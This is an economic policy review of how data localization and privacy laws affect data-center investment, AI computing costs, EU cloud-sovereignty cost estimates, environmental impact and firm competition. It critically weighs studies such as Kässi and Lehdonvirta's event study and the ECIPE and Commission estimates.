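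The best evidence comes from Kässi and Lehdonvirta of Aalto University in Finland, who used their grading of privacy laws to study new data centers in the same 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They count a law as strict if it reaches level 4, the GDPR's level, and 71 countries had such laws by 2024. Most of these laws restrict data transfers abroad without banning them, so the study is only weak evidence of what companies do when transfers become illegal.

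### Comparing countries before and after a new law

A country that passes a strict law and then gains data centers might have gained them anyway, since the industry grew nearly everywhere in these years. An event study accounts for this by comparing countries that change their law with countries that don't. For example, if new sites rise from four to seven a year in countries that adopt a law, and from three to five in the others, the law's estimated effect is one extra site a year. This is the adopters' gain of three minus the others' gain of two.

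Countries adopted their laws in different years, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta lined them up by year of adoption. They compared them only with countries that had not yet adopted a strict law or never did. A country that adopted one in 2012 might still be gaining sites because of it in 2018, so comparing the 2018 adopters with that country would hide part of their gain.

The counts come from a commercial property database that S&P, a financial data company, compiles from company filings. It covers listed companies and large private operators well but misses many small domestic operators and government facilities. The data are also very lopsided, since countries gained no sites in 68 percent of the yearly observations, while one country gained 189 in a single year.

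### Where new sites appeared

| Countries | Number that adopted a strict law | New sites a year before the law | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 3.19 | +0.68 | 0.97 |
| Industries closer to final consumers | 38 | 3.98 | +1.33 | 0.66 |
| Industries further from final consumers | 33 | 2.18 | +0.08 | 0.29 |
| Larger economies | 44 | 4.81 | +1.05 | 0.58 |
| Smaller economies | 26 | 0.04 | +0.005 | 0.044 |

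The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For all countries together, that range runs from a loss of 1.2 sites a year to a gain of 2.6, so the study can't rule out an average effect of zero.

The clearest gain is in countries whose industries sell mostly to final consumers, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta assume handle more personal data than, say, steelmakers. These countries gained an estimated 1.3 extra sites a year, a third more than before, with a range from just above zero to 2.6. But the researchers tested six groups of countries, and testing more groups makes it likelier that one will show a gain by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.18, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 18 percent of the time. When they also capped each country's busiest years to limit the influence of a few building booms, the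 corrected p-value fell to 0.001. Capping is a common precaution with such lopsided data, and the estimate stayed much the same, at about 1.5 sites. But the result doesn't pass the corrected test without capping, so it is only moderately strong.

The estimate also fell by more than half between versions of the study. In slides from January 2026, Kässi and Lehdonvirta reported a gain of 3.0 sites a year for the same group, or 86 percent. Before the April version, they revised the data and reclassified some laws, for example moving the United States from level 3 to level 0, and the number of countries with strict laws rose from 63 to 71.

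Smaller economies show no response, and this estimate is precise. The 26 adopters in this group together gained about one new site a year before their laws, and the laws barely changed that. The researchers sometimes call these countries poorer, but they divided countries by total GDP, so the group would also include a small rich country such as Malta.

Counting sites gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus, but the counts are more reliable than Kässi and Lehdonvirta's estimates of power capacity, which use a second database. Consumer-oriented countries added an average of 17.3 megawatts a year before their laws, and the estimated increase afterwards is 78.7 megawatts a year. That increase is hard to believe because, spread over 1.3 extra sites, it comes to about 60 megawatts each, when earlier sites averaged about four. The database records each site's latest known capacity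 and credits all of it to the opening year, even if the owner expanded the site later. For the countries further from consumers, the estimate is a loss of 27.7 megawatts a year, nearly three times what they had been adding.

### How well the result survives checks

Before the laws, the countries that adopted them gained sites at a similar pace to the comparison countries, so the laws don't seem to have followed an existing boom. The results also barely change when the researchers account for the quality of each country's courts and regulators or use other statistical methods.

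Cryptocurrency mines provide a further check. They need buildings and electricity like other data centers but don't process personal data, so a privacy law should not affect them. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no change in the number of mines. This makes it less likely that general tax breaks or better company reporting explain the main result, although a government program aimed at cloud companies could still explain it if the program began at the same time as the law.

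The evidence on displacement, meaning whether computing brought home is lost by other countries, is weaker. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found no change in the number of new sites elsewhere in a region when one country tightened its law. They say their test would have detected German investment moving to Ireland or Finland, but the United Nations scheme they cite puts Germany in Western Europe and the other two in Northern Europe, so a test within those regions would miss such a move. EU members also came under the GDPR together, so a country's neighbors were often changing their laws at the same time.

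The test also can't detect losses in a distant host such as the United States. The researchers think such losses are unlikely because distance slows services down, but this argument is weaker for AI, whose users already wait seconds for an answer. If the computing came neither from neighbors nor from farther away, it's unclear what the laws moved into the country.

*Regulating the cloud*, a thesis from the same university that Lehdonvirta supervised and Kässi advised, casts more doubt on the result. It applied a similar method to hyperscalers' announcements of new zones in their cloud regions and found no evidence that strict transfer laws led to more of them, even in the largest economies. Its explanation is that hyperscalers build where they find energy, scale and existing networks, and comply with transfer laws by changing contracts and internal organization. Both findings could be true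 if other companies built the extra sites, but Kässi and Lehdonvirta's data don't show who built them.

Meyer (2026), in *Regulatory Power Beyond the Brussels Effect*, argues from a case study that EU rules attract cloud capacity. Legal obstacles to sending data abroad lead customers to ask for storage in Europe, and cloud companies build there to keep those customers. This mechanism is plausible, but a single case can't show how much the companies would have built there anyway.

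Kässi and Lehdonvirta calculate that without the laws, the consumer-oriented adopters would have had 22 percent fewer sites by 2024, and all 71 adopters together would have had 15 percent fewer. The 15 percent figure deserves little weight because it depends on the average effect, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

### Less computing, but more of it at home

Other research has found that the GDPR led firms to use less computing. Kässi and Lehdonvirta use a simple model to show how a country could still gain data centers. In the model, a law requires companies to do at least a certain share of their computing at home. If local computing is no more expensive than remote computing, they already do all of it at home and the law changes nothing. If it is more expensive, they do exactly the required share at home and pay an average price of

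p = r + (l − r) × s

Here r is the price of remote computing, l is the price of local computing, and s is the required local share.

Suppose remote computing costs 1.0 per unit and local computing costs 1.3, and a new law raises the local share from 20 to 50 percent. The average price rises from 1.06 to 1.15. If demand falls in proportion to price, a country that used 100 units now uses about 92. Half of those are local, so local use rises from 20 units to 46, while remote use falls from 80 to 46.

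Revenue at local data centers more than doubles, from 26 to 60, a gain that a government would notice and welcome. The data centers' customers still pay 106 in total but get 8 percent less computing.

Demand reacts more strongly to price in the researchers' own equations. If demand fell with the square of the price, total use would drop by 15 percent, but local use would still more than double, to 42 units. From there, raising the required share further would reduce local use only if local computing cost more than three times as much as remote computing.

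The model can also explain why small economies gain nothing, because local computing has a fixed cost. Suppose a data center needs at least 20 units of demand to be worth building. In the example country, the law raises local demand from 20 units to 46, enough for two data centers instead of one. In a country a tenth of the size, demand rises from 2 units to 4.6, still too little for one. Companies there would have to pay for an underused site, find a legal way to keep using foreign data centers, or go without the computing.

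Kässi and Lehdonvirta designed the model to explain their results, so its agreement with those results is weak evidence for it. They also tested a new prediction, that the response should be larger where local computing is cheaper, and found a larger response in countries that generate more electricity, where they expect power to be cheaper. But those countries are mostly the larger economies, so this may be the same pattern the model was designed to explain.

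The model also treats all computing as alike, but training frontier AI takes advanced chips that export controls may prevent a country from buying. Kässi and Lehdonvirta acknowledge that a transfer law could therefore bring ordinary data centers home and leave the country just as dependent on foreign computing for frontier AI.

### Investment under strict mandates

The estimated gains grow as the laws get stricter, which suggests that a strict mandate might attract more data centers than the GDPR did. But few countries have adopted the strictest general laws, and the study leaves out rules for single sectors. The evidence on such mandates comes from individual countries, with no comparison group.

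India's 2018 rule on payment data produced the most visible investment. In May 2019 Mastercard announced that it would invest another $1 billion in India, with a significant part going to a center that would process Indian transactions there. According to Inc42's *Mastercard Begins To Delete Indian Users Data From Global Servers*, the center would cost around $350 million, open within 18 months and, by the company's account, employ 1,000 people, which comes to about $350,000 per job. In July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India (2021) still barred Mastercard from signing up new domestic customers because it hadn't met the storage rule. Mastercard had good reason to accept this treatment in a market as large as India's, but a smaller country could not count on companies doing the same.

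Indonesia's experience was more mixed. A 2012 regulation required companies that provided "public services" online to keep their data centers in the country. According to DCD, a data center trade magazine, the rule helped domestic data center companies because foreign firms had to build their own sites or rent space from them. Separate rules for banks also filled the banks' data centers and created new demand for rented space. When the government proposed relaxing the 2012 regulation, the domestic data center companies protested.

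But Orissa International's *Indonesia Gives Green Light to Allow Overseas Data Placement* (2019) says that the government mostly didn't enforce the regulation, and that foreign technology companies still saw it as an obstacle to investing. The Jakarta Post's *Firms based in Indonesia prefer to store data overseas* (2019) reported that many companies kept their data abroad, where storage was cheaper and more reliable, and that the government had dropped its plan to make private companies store data at home. Google, Amazon and Alibaba were all opening or planning data centers in Indonesia while the government debated the change. Indonesia's population and fast-growing economy are a more likely explanation for their arrival than a rule that the government rarely enforced and was about to loosen.

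Growth in Russia's data center market slowed after the country's 2015 localization mandate. EWDN's *Russia's data center market to reach several hundred million USD in 2015* reported growth of over 20 percent a year before the law took effect, and forecast that the law would stimulate the market. Within three years, an industry commentator in DCD put growth at 10 to 12 percent, at most half the rate of three or four years earlier, and blamed the country's economic crisis. The mandate may have limited the slowdown, but these figures can't show whether it did. More data centers can also coincide with less investment elsewhere. The Moscow Times' *Data Law Will Cost Russia $6 Billion* (2015) reported an ECIPE forecast that the mandate and earlier privacy rules could reduce investment across the Russian economy by 1.41 percent.

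Reliable figures on tax revenue are missing for all three countries, and the only figure for jobs comes from Mastercard itself. Spending on a data center also overstates what the host country gains. Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021) points out that demand for data centers adds to India's GDP only if Indian companies meet it, and not if the equipment comes from abroad. Much of the spending on an AI data center therefore adds little to the host country's GDP, because it goes to chips that nearly every country imports.

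Carnegie scored several kinds of mandate on their likely economic benefits to India. Those that required local storage but let companies process the data anywhere scored highest. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, such as 36 percent for extra demand for local goods and services and 8 percent for the risk of foreign retaliation. Such a mandate would do little to bring AI computing to India, since companies could still run their models abroad.

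## What local computing costs AI developers and users

A mandate that keeps AI computing in a country can impose three costs. The first and most expensive is training a frontier model domestically. The second is running a model that someone else trained, which costs far less. The third is the value of what people could have done with better foreign AI if the rules had allowed it, which doesn't appear in any budget. Very few countries will ever pay the first cost, but a strict mandate usually imposes the other two.

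### Training a frontier model at home

A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey. It needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data center costs almost $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out. Projects in Europe cost similar sums. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) lists an €8.5 billion AI data center that the cloud company Nebius is building in Finland.

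The lower end of the cluster estimate is probably out of date. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, has 946 megawatts for its computers. Woodward and Rogoyski report about 550,000 chips there, which works out at 1.7 kilowatts per chip. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 172 megawatts before cooling, close to the top of their range. The gigawatt data center also costs $40 million per megawatt, compared with $23 million to $28 million per megawatt for the cluster. The cluster estimate may therefore describe older, cheaper chips.

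A training run costs less than the cluster it runs on because it uses up only part of the cluster's life, but a country that starts with nothing has to buy the whole cluster before its first run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a single run would cost over $1 billion by 2027 and about $12 billion in 2029, though growth may slow as developers run short of electricity, capital and data. These figures exclude research staff, who account for a quarter to a half of the total development cost.

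Matching an old model is much cheaper than matching a new one. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would therefore cost less than $10 million to match in 2026. A middle-sized country can afford that, but its model would be behind those of the leading developers.

A mandate can also make training more expensive by limiting which clouds a developer may use. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz 2026), a brief for the think tank ICLE, compares AI clouds using ratings by the consultancy SemiAnalysis. Even at the same hourly price, a large training job costs about 15 percent more on a silver-rated cluster than on a gold-rated one, or $150 million more on a $1 billion run. This is because breakdowns and slow repairs waste time that the customer has paid for.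 The difference is under 1 percent for running finished models. Only three EU-based companies appear in the top three of the five grades.

### Running models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government that only wants to run models would spend between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would buy enough domestic computing to serve the government and critical infrastructure with open-weight or licensed models. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost a few million dollars more, and staff to test and operate the systems would cost tens of millions a year. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but they suggest that many countries that could never train a frontier model could afford to run models.

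How much AI this money buys depends heavily on how busy the chips are. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour whether it is working or idle. The cost of an hour of useful work is

cost per useful hour = hourly cost ÷ share of hours in use

A useful hour costs $2.50 at 80 percent use and $5 at 40 percent. A cluster that worked at full capacity for 40 office hours a week and then stood idle would be in use 24 percent of the time, and a useful hour would cost $8.40.

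Low use of chips adds far more to the cost of computing than expensive electricity does. Woodward and Rogoyski note that industrial electricity in Europe costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and an efficient cooling system. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 12 cents to each hour of computing. Doubling the electricity price adds another 12 cents, while a fall in the chip's use from 80 to 40 percent adds $2.50.

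A country can limit the cost of a mandate by letting domestic data centers serve as many customers as possible. An operator could rent its machines to businesses when ministries close for the day, or use them for training jobs overnight. Rules that reserve machines for government work or split demand among several small national providers prevent this.

### The chip shortage

These costs have risen because AI chips are scarce. According to SemiAnalysis figures in Barczentewicz's brief, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although Nvidia had already released two newer generations of chips. If the chip is in use 40 percent of the time, the cost of each hour of use rises from $4.25 to $5.88.

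Nearly all the main AI chips now depend on one family of production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis expected AI to take about 60 percent of those lines' output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. TSMC can't expand quickly, because the dust-free factory space takes years to build. The special memory that AI chips use is also scarce, and each unit takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity as ordinary memory. By April 2026, customers had booked all the rental computing capacity due to open before late summer. The biggest AI developers sign contracts for four or five years, which few European buyers can match.

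A mandate raises demand for chips in one country without increasing the world's supply. Local buyers have to outbid others or wait, and in the meantime the companies that must obey the mandate have less computing power. The EU would have little spare capacity for them. The European Commission's impact assessment for its Cloud and AI Development Act projects that without new policies, EU data center capacity will fall 19 gigawatts (range 12 to 23) short of demand by 2036.

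But the shortage also makes it easier to keep domestic chips in use, since operators can rent out idle machines at a good price. A country that bought its chips before prices rose may have made money on them. The shortage is therefore a stronger argument against imposing a strict mandate at short notice than against building domestic capacity over several years.

### Going without better foreign services

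The third cost can exceed the other two, because useful AI is worth much more than the computing behind it. Barczentewicz cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that frontier models can bring productivity gains worth five to ten times what customers pay. Suppose a European engineering company spends €100,000 a year on a frontier model and gets €500,000 worth of work from it. If a mandate forces the company to use a model that is 20 percent less useful, it loses €100,000 worth of work a year. That equals its AI bill, so even free local computing would only offset the loss.

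The loss in usefulness from relying on the permitted model changes over time. In May 2026, Barczentewicz wrote that the gap between the best closed and open-weight models had widened over the previous year. But Woodward and Rogoyski take the release of Kimi K3 in July as evidence that the gap can narrow quickly, at least outside cybersecurity.

The largest estimate of this cost comes from Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025). It projects that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP after ten years of adoption, but only €400 billion with less powerful tools. Access to the best AI would thus be worth €800 billion, or more than 4 percent of the EU's GDP. Google Cloud, which would lose business under an EU-only rule, has promoted the €1.2 trillion figure in *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock EUR1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025).

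The €800 billion is probably far more than a mandate would cost, because less powerful tools also improve. If the gain grew steadily to €1.2 trillion over ten years, it would grow by €120 billion a year. With models always one year behind, Europe would be €120 billion short in the tenth year. It would be €800 billion short only if its models were nearly seven years behind, and open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than that.

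### Five policies for Asia-Pacific

*The economics of sovereign AI* (2026), by the consultancy Oxford Economics, tries to estimate both the direct cost of domestic AI and the loss from using AI later. The AI Adoption Initiative, a network of policy experts that wants governments to speed up AI use, commissioned the study.

The study compares five policy approaches in order of strictness. According to Computer Weekly's *Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions*, the most open approach lets companies use global clouds and requires only a narrow set of highly sensitive work to stay in the country. The strictest requires a domestically owned "full AI stack", from data centers to models and applications. The three in between differ in how many of these layers they restrict.

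The economists' model adds up what each country would spend on data centers, chips and staff training, then estimates how much GDP the country would lose because companies adopt AI more slowly. Under the stricter approaches, adoption comes three to five years later, while the country builds its own infrastructure and skills. After that, adoption is permanently lower because companies face higher costs and have less choice.

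Mohanty estimates in *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back* that under the strictest approach, Japan would spend an extra $149.7 billion between 2025 and 2035, or about 0.3 percent of its GDP over the period. India would spend an extra $102.5 billion (0.2 percent of GDP) and Singapore $29.1 billion (0.4 percent). Slower adoption would cost Japan another $58.2 billion by 2035 and India another $54.7 billion.

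The direct costs look too low to give a country its own frontier AI. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price, Japan's $149.7 billion would buy fewer than four one-gigawatt data centers over 11 years. Leicht estimated that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. The study's "full stack" therefore probably means domestic systems well behind the frontier.

The losses from slower adoption are hard to interpret. Henry Worthington, a managing director at Oxford Economics, told Computer Weekly that delayed adoption probably causes more of the GDP loss than direct spending does. But Japan's published loss from slower adoption is well under half of its direct cost. Both could be right if the $58.2 billion is the loss in 2035 alone, though Computer Weekly describes it as cumulative. Adding the two costs together would also be a mistake, because the study measures direct costs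 against a policy that relies on safeguards such as encryption and audits, but measures slower adoption against a world without restrictions.

Worthington named South Korea as a country that still pursues costly policies, because its security rules for public-sector clouds long kept foreign companies out. The study excludes China on the grounds that few countries could match the size of its market. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the region's only example of a country that built a successful AI industry behind high barriers.

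The study provides evidence against requiring everything to be domestic, but little evidence against a narrow mandate. Even its most open approach keeps some sensitive work in the country, and Worthington himself recommended different safeguards for different uses.

### Two estimates for the EU's Act

Cost estimates for the EU's proposed Act range from under €1 billion to €233 billion. The low ones come from the Commission. According to Agence Europe, its impact assessment puts the cost of moving public systems to suitable clouds at between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030. Adding a shared cloud platform for public authorities brings the total to between €820 million and €4.4 billion.

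The Commission assumed that 70 percent of public uses would need only assurance level 1, which American companies can generally meet. Another 20 percent would need level 2, 9 percent level 3, and 1 percent level 4. It based these shares on discussions with just three public authorities.

The Commission's total looks too low given its own estimates for individual authorities. A medium-sized town would pay €4.7 million to €6 million over five years to move about 30 percent of its systems, and a ministry would pay €16.6 million to €18.6 million. The upper estimate of €4 billion for the total would cover about 850 towns at €4.7 million each, with nothing left for ministries, hospitals or police forces. The EU has far more public authorities than that. Many may have little to move, but the total still seems to cover only a small part of the public sector.

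The high estimates come from ECIPE's *The Real-World Economic Impact of the Cloud and AI Development Act* (October 2026). CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, commissioned the study. Rudra (2026), in *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe's Digital Independence*, reports the study's three scenarios for 2027 to 2036, costing €35.6 billion, €115 billion and €233 billion. They differ in how much work needs the two strictest levels and how far the rules apply to private companies. ECIPE doesn't present any of them as a forecast.

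In the middle scenario, 20 percent of the affected work needs level 3 or 4, twice the Commission's share. The rules also cover a quarter of cloud use in essential private industries such as banking and energy. Moving to new providers and rewriting software account for 69 percent of the cost, and higher cloud prices for about 30 percent. Delayed digital projects make up the rest.

Rewriting software for a different cloud is expensive because many programs depend on features that only one cloud company offers. If a tax office built its filing system around Amazon's database, for instance, moving to a French cloud would require its programmers to rebuild the parts that rely on that database and test the whole system again.

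Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from their difference in scope. The table starts with ECIPE's middle scenario and removes its broader assumptions one at a time. Only the first two figures and the last are published. The others are estimates based on the assumptions that costs fall in proportion to the work covered and that moving makes up the same share of public costs as it does of total costs.

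| What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| ECIPE's middle scenario | €115 billion |
| Public bodies only | €33.3 billion |
| With 10 percent of work at levels 3 and 4 instead of 20 | about €17 billion |
| Without higher cloud prices and delayed projects | about €11 billion |
| The Commission's upper estimate for moving systems | €4 billion |

Scope and the two strictest levels therefore explain most of the difference. The remaining gap of nearly three to one presumably reflects different views on how many systems have to move and how much software needs rewriting. ECIPE may be more accurate on that point, since the Commission's total would cover so few towns.

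The private costs, about €80 billion, are much more speculative because they would arise only if the Commission used its power under Article 31 to extend the rules to private companies. *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026), a CCIA press release, attributes their size to how much essential private organizations spend on clouds, which is roughly 15 times what public buyers spend. Covering even a quarter of their use would therefore affect nearly four times as much spending as covering the whole public sector. A CCIA official quoted in the release calls these costs "not hypothetical but inevitable", a much stronger claim than the study makes.

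The European Commission can't dismiss them entirely, though, because the preferred option in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) includes measures for essential private organizations. A government that votes for Article 31 should know what using it would cost.

Peters also says that €115 billion is six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. Agence Europe gives an upper total of €4.4 billion, so this and the €18 billion evidently measure different things. Either way, ECIPE's €33.3 billion for public bodies is a fairer comparison for the Act as proposed than the €115 billion.

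ECIPE's cost estimates also vary by country. In the middle scenario, the average cost over the ten years is €548 per worker, but it is €396 in Germany and €905 in Denmark. Germany, France, Spain and Italy already apply national cloud rules to some public bodies, so the Act would add less to their costs. Smaller countries with few qualifying suppliers might have to buy from larger neighbors at higher prices.

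### The Commission's estimate of benefits

The Commission expects the Act to save public authorities between €21 billion and €61 billion over ten years, far more than it would cost them. A significant share would come from joint purchasing, which would cover 2 percent of national purchases of cloud and AI services at first and 20 percent after ten years. Open-source software and sharing of idle computers would also save money, according to the executive summary. Cloud companies would save money because one audit would be valid throughout the EU.

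These savings don't depend on excluding foreign suppliers. Governments could buy together, share computers and use open-source software while still allowing American companies to bid, and more bidders might lower prices further. The savings are a poor argument for the strict assurance levels. Those levels are justified only if their protection against foreign access or a cut-off is worth the cost, and neither the savings estimate nor ECIPE's study puts a value on that protection.

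The European Commission's internal reviewers were also skeptical. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) includes two negative verdicts on earlier drafts of the impact assessment. In the first, the board called the benefit-to-cost ratios "not plausible". In the second, it said that the benefits still appeared too high, the transition costs were incomplete, and arbitrary assumptions seemed to drive the results. The board approved a third version but still asked the Commission to include the cost of moving systems in its summary of costs and benefits.

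If ECIPE's cost estimate of €33.3 billion were right, the Act would still save public bodies money at the Commission's highest estimate of savings, but would leave them about €12 billion worse off at its lowest. If governments could get the same savings without the strict levels, protection would cost the full €33.3 billion, or about €3.3 billion a year across the EU for ten years.

### Electricity, water and carbon

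Local computing can also use more energy and water, particularly in poorer countries. The average company-run data center uses 1.92 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, while a hyperscaler's uses 1.14. Moving work from a hyperscaler's data center to an average company-run one would therefore raise electricity use by 68 percent. A new, well-designed domestic site could avoid much of this increase. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board nevertheless asked the Commission to explain how small European cloud companies could become so much more efficient.

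Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, modeled a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips in four countries. They assumed a fairly inefficient data center, cooled by evaporating water, and average emissions from each country's power grid:

| Country | Water, million liters a year | Carbon dioxide, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
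| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Water is a minor problem for a cluster of this size. The Emirati figure equals the annual use of fewer than 190 residents, who each use more than 500 liters a day. But a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need over 3 billion liters a year, in one of the driest countries in the world. Immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, would cut water use by 98 percent, and a rich country like the Emirates can afford it.

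Carbon emissions depend mainly on how a country generates its electricity. Kenya's emissions are low because its grid is clean. Syed and colleagues calculate that the same cluster would emit 412 tons a year in Sweden, about one thirty-fifth of what it would emit in Bangladesh. Sweden has one of the cleanest grids in the world, so this comparison overstates the benefit of hosting abroad. A Bangladeshi company might well use a data center in India instead, where emissions would be only 4 percent lower than at home.

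Even the extra carbon relative to Sweden is a modest part of the total cost. At $100 per ton, the difference of about 13,900 tons would cost $1.4 million a year, while running 1,024 chips at $2 an hour costs about $18 million a year.

Electricity supply is a more serious problem for Bangladesh. The grid reaches nearly everyone, but power rationing is common, and a data center that runs day and night competes with homes and clinics for power. Backup diesel generators can emit two to three times as much carbon per unit of electricity as the dirtiest national grid. More than a fifth of the country also floods in an average year, which limits the safe building sites. Syed and colleagues recommend that countries in this position use small language models, which need far fewer chips and much less power, instead of trying to train frontier models.

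## Which firms enter, leave and grow

Localization mandates can raise costs for domestic companies as well as their foreign rivals. Governments often present the mandates as helping small domestic companies, which gain room to grow when foreign rivals' costs rise, but in the earlier example of six national data centers, the smaller company was the one that could no longer cover its costs. Few studies directly measure how strict mandates affect companies of different sizes. Most of the evidence comes from the GDPR, because it took effect across the EU on one day and researchers can compare European companies with American ones.

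The GDPR is an imperfect proxy for a localization mandate because many of its costs come from duties other than its limits on data transfers, such as getting consent, keeping records and deleting data on request. It also applies to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based, so it gives domestic companies no automatic advantage. A mandate usually favors domestic companies because they are more likely to have servers in the country already. The GDPR studies are therefore better evidence of how a costly data rule affects small companies relative to large ones than of how a mandate affects domestic companies relative to foreign ones.

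### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. It found that over a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and that the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent.

In their model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds its cost. The GDPR raised the cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowered the revenue. Old apps with few users left the market because it wasn't worth making them comply, which did users little harm. The apps that developers never launched matter more, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the law also deterred some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year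 fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, app use would be 30.6 percent lower, and users would lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps beyond what they pay.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it was already removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018 and about half a million more by the end of April, all before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no similar drop. Europe provided less than 18 percent of Google Play's revenue, so it is hard to believe that a European law made a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

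This is a strong objection to the figure for exits but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Until mid-2017, developers added about 200,000 apps a quarter to each store, and by late 2018 they were adding half as many to each. Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter reviews discouraged new apps, but those reviews can't explain the fall at Apple. However, Apple also became stricter in 2017, when it began rejecting apps built from commercial templates. The decline in both stores also began well before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, which is possible because the EU had passed it in 2016.

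The GDPR covers every app with European users, so the researchers had no unaffected apps to compare with. Their survey of 650 German developers gives a rough check. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey understates the effect because it missed developers who had quit and ideas that nobody developed. Even so, the GDPR probably caused much less than the whole drop in new apps. The estimated 32 percent loss to users depends on that drop, so it is probably too high.

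A privacy law can also weaken established companies by making the personal data they have collected less useful. *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition* reports that after the GDPR, competition increased among free apps but decreased among paid ones. Free apps often depend on advertising that uses personal data, so their established developers may have had more to lose. A storage rule would not have this effect, because it lets companies keep using the data they already have.

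### Data costs and company size

The best evidence on costs comes from the billing records of a large cloud company. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used these records to follow 37,304 firms, some using only European data centers and the others only American ones. They matched the two groups by industry and by how much they had used the cloud before the GDPR. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing about 26 percent less data than the American firms and using 15 percent less computing.

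Because firms' use of data fell more than their use of computing, the researchers could estimate how much more expensive data had become. They first used earlier price changes to measure how easily firms replace one with the other. Firms did not do so easily: a 10 percent rise in the relative price of data lowered the ratio of data to computing by only 3 to 4 percent. The researchers then calculated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22 percent rise in the cost of data overall, 28 percent for software companies and 15 percent for manufacturers.

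Total production costs rose far less, by about 0.6 percent in software, 0.2 percent in services and 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Data accounts for less than a quarter of what firms spend on data and computing together, and both are a small part of most firms' budgets. Across the EU industries in the study, the extra cost still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

The cost of data rose less for larger firms. The true disadvantage for small firms is probably greater than estimated, because the estimates leave out fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer. The sample also leaves out multinational firms, which are often the largest. The cost estimates may also be too low overall, because they put the increase in the combined cost of data and computing at only 3.9 percent, which is small to explain a 15 percent fall in computing. Firms moving work to another cloud or to their own machines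 probably doesn't explain the fall, since the results were similar for firms with a single cloud provider and for startups, which rarely have their own servers. Fear of fines may have made firms more cautious than the cost alone would.

A local storage rule could have effects of a similar size. Firms in the OECD's survey expected their data management costs to rise by 16 percent, which would be a nuisance for a furniture maker but a serious problem for a company that spends most of its money on data. If an AI startup spends half its budget on data and computing, and a mandate makes both 16 percent more expensive, its total costs rise by 8 percent.

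### Suppliers to websites

Data rules can also change which suppliers companies choose. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for placing advertisements, counting visitors and other services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

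Concentration can rise this much without any large vendor gaining a customer. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Suppose four vendors have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, which gives an index of 3,000. If websites drop the smallest vendor and don't replace it, the other three have about 44, 33 and 22 percent. The index rises 19 percent, to about 3,580, although the three vendors have as many customers as before.

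By the end of 2018, according to Johnson and colleagues, both changes had faded except among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Websites may have dropped vendors as a precaution and taken them back once they saw little risk of punishment. A consistently enforced mandate could therefore have a more lasting effect. It would also give the largest suppliers a further advantage, because a company that needs servers in many countries will look for a supplier that already has them.

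### Venture capital

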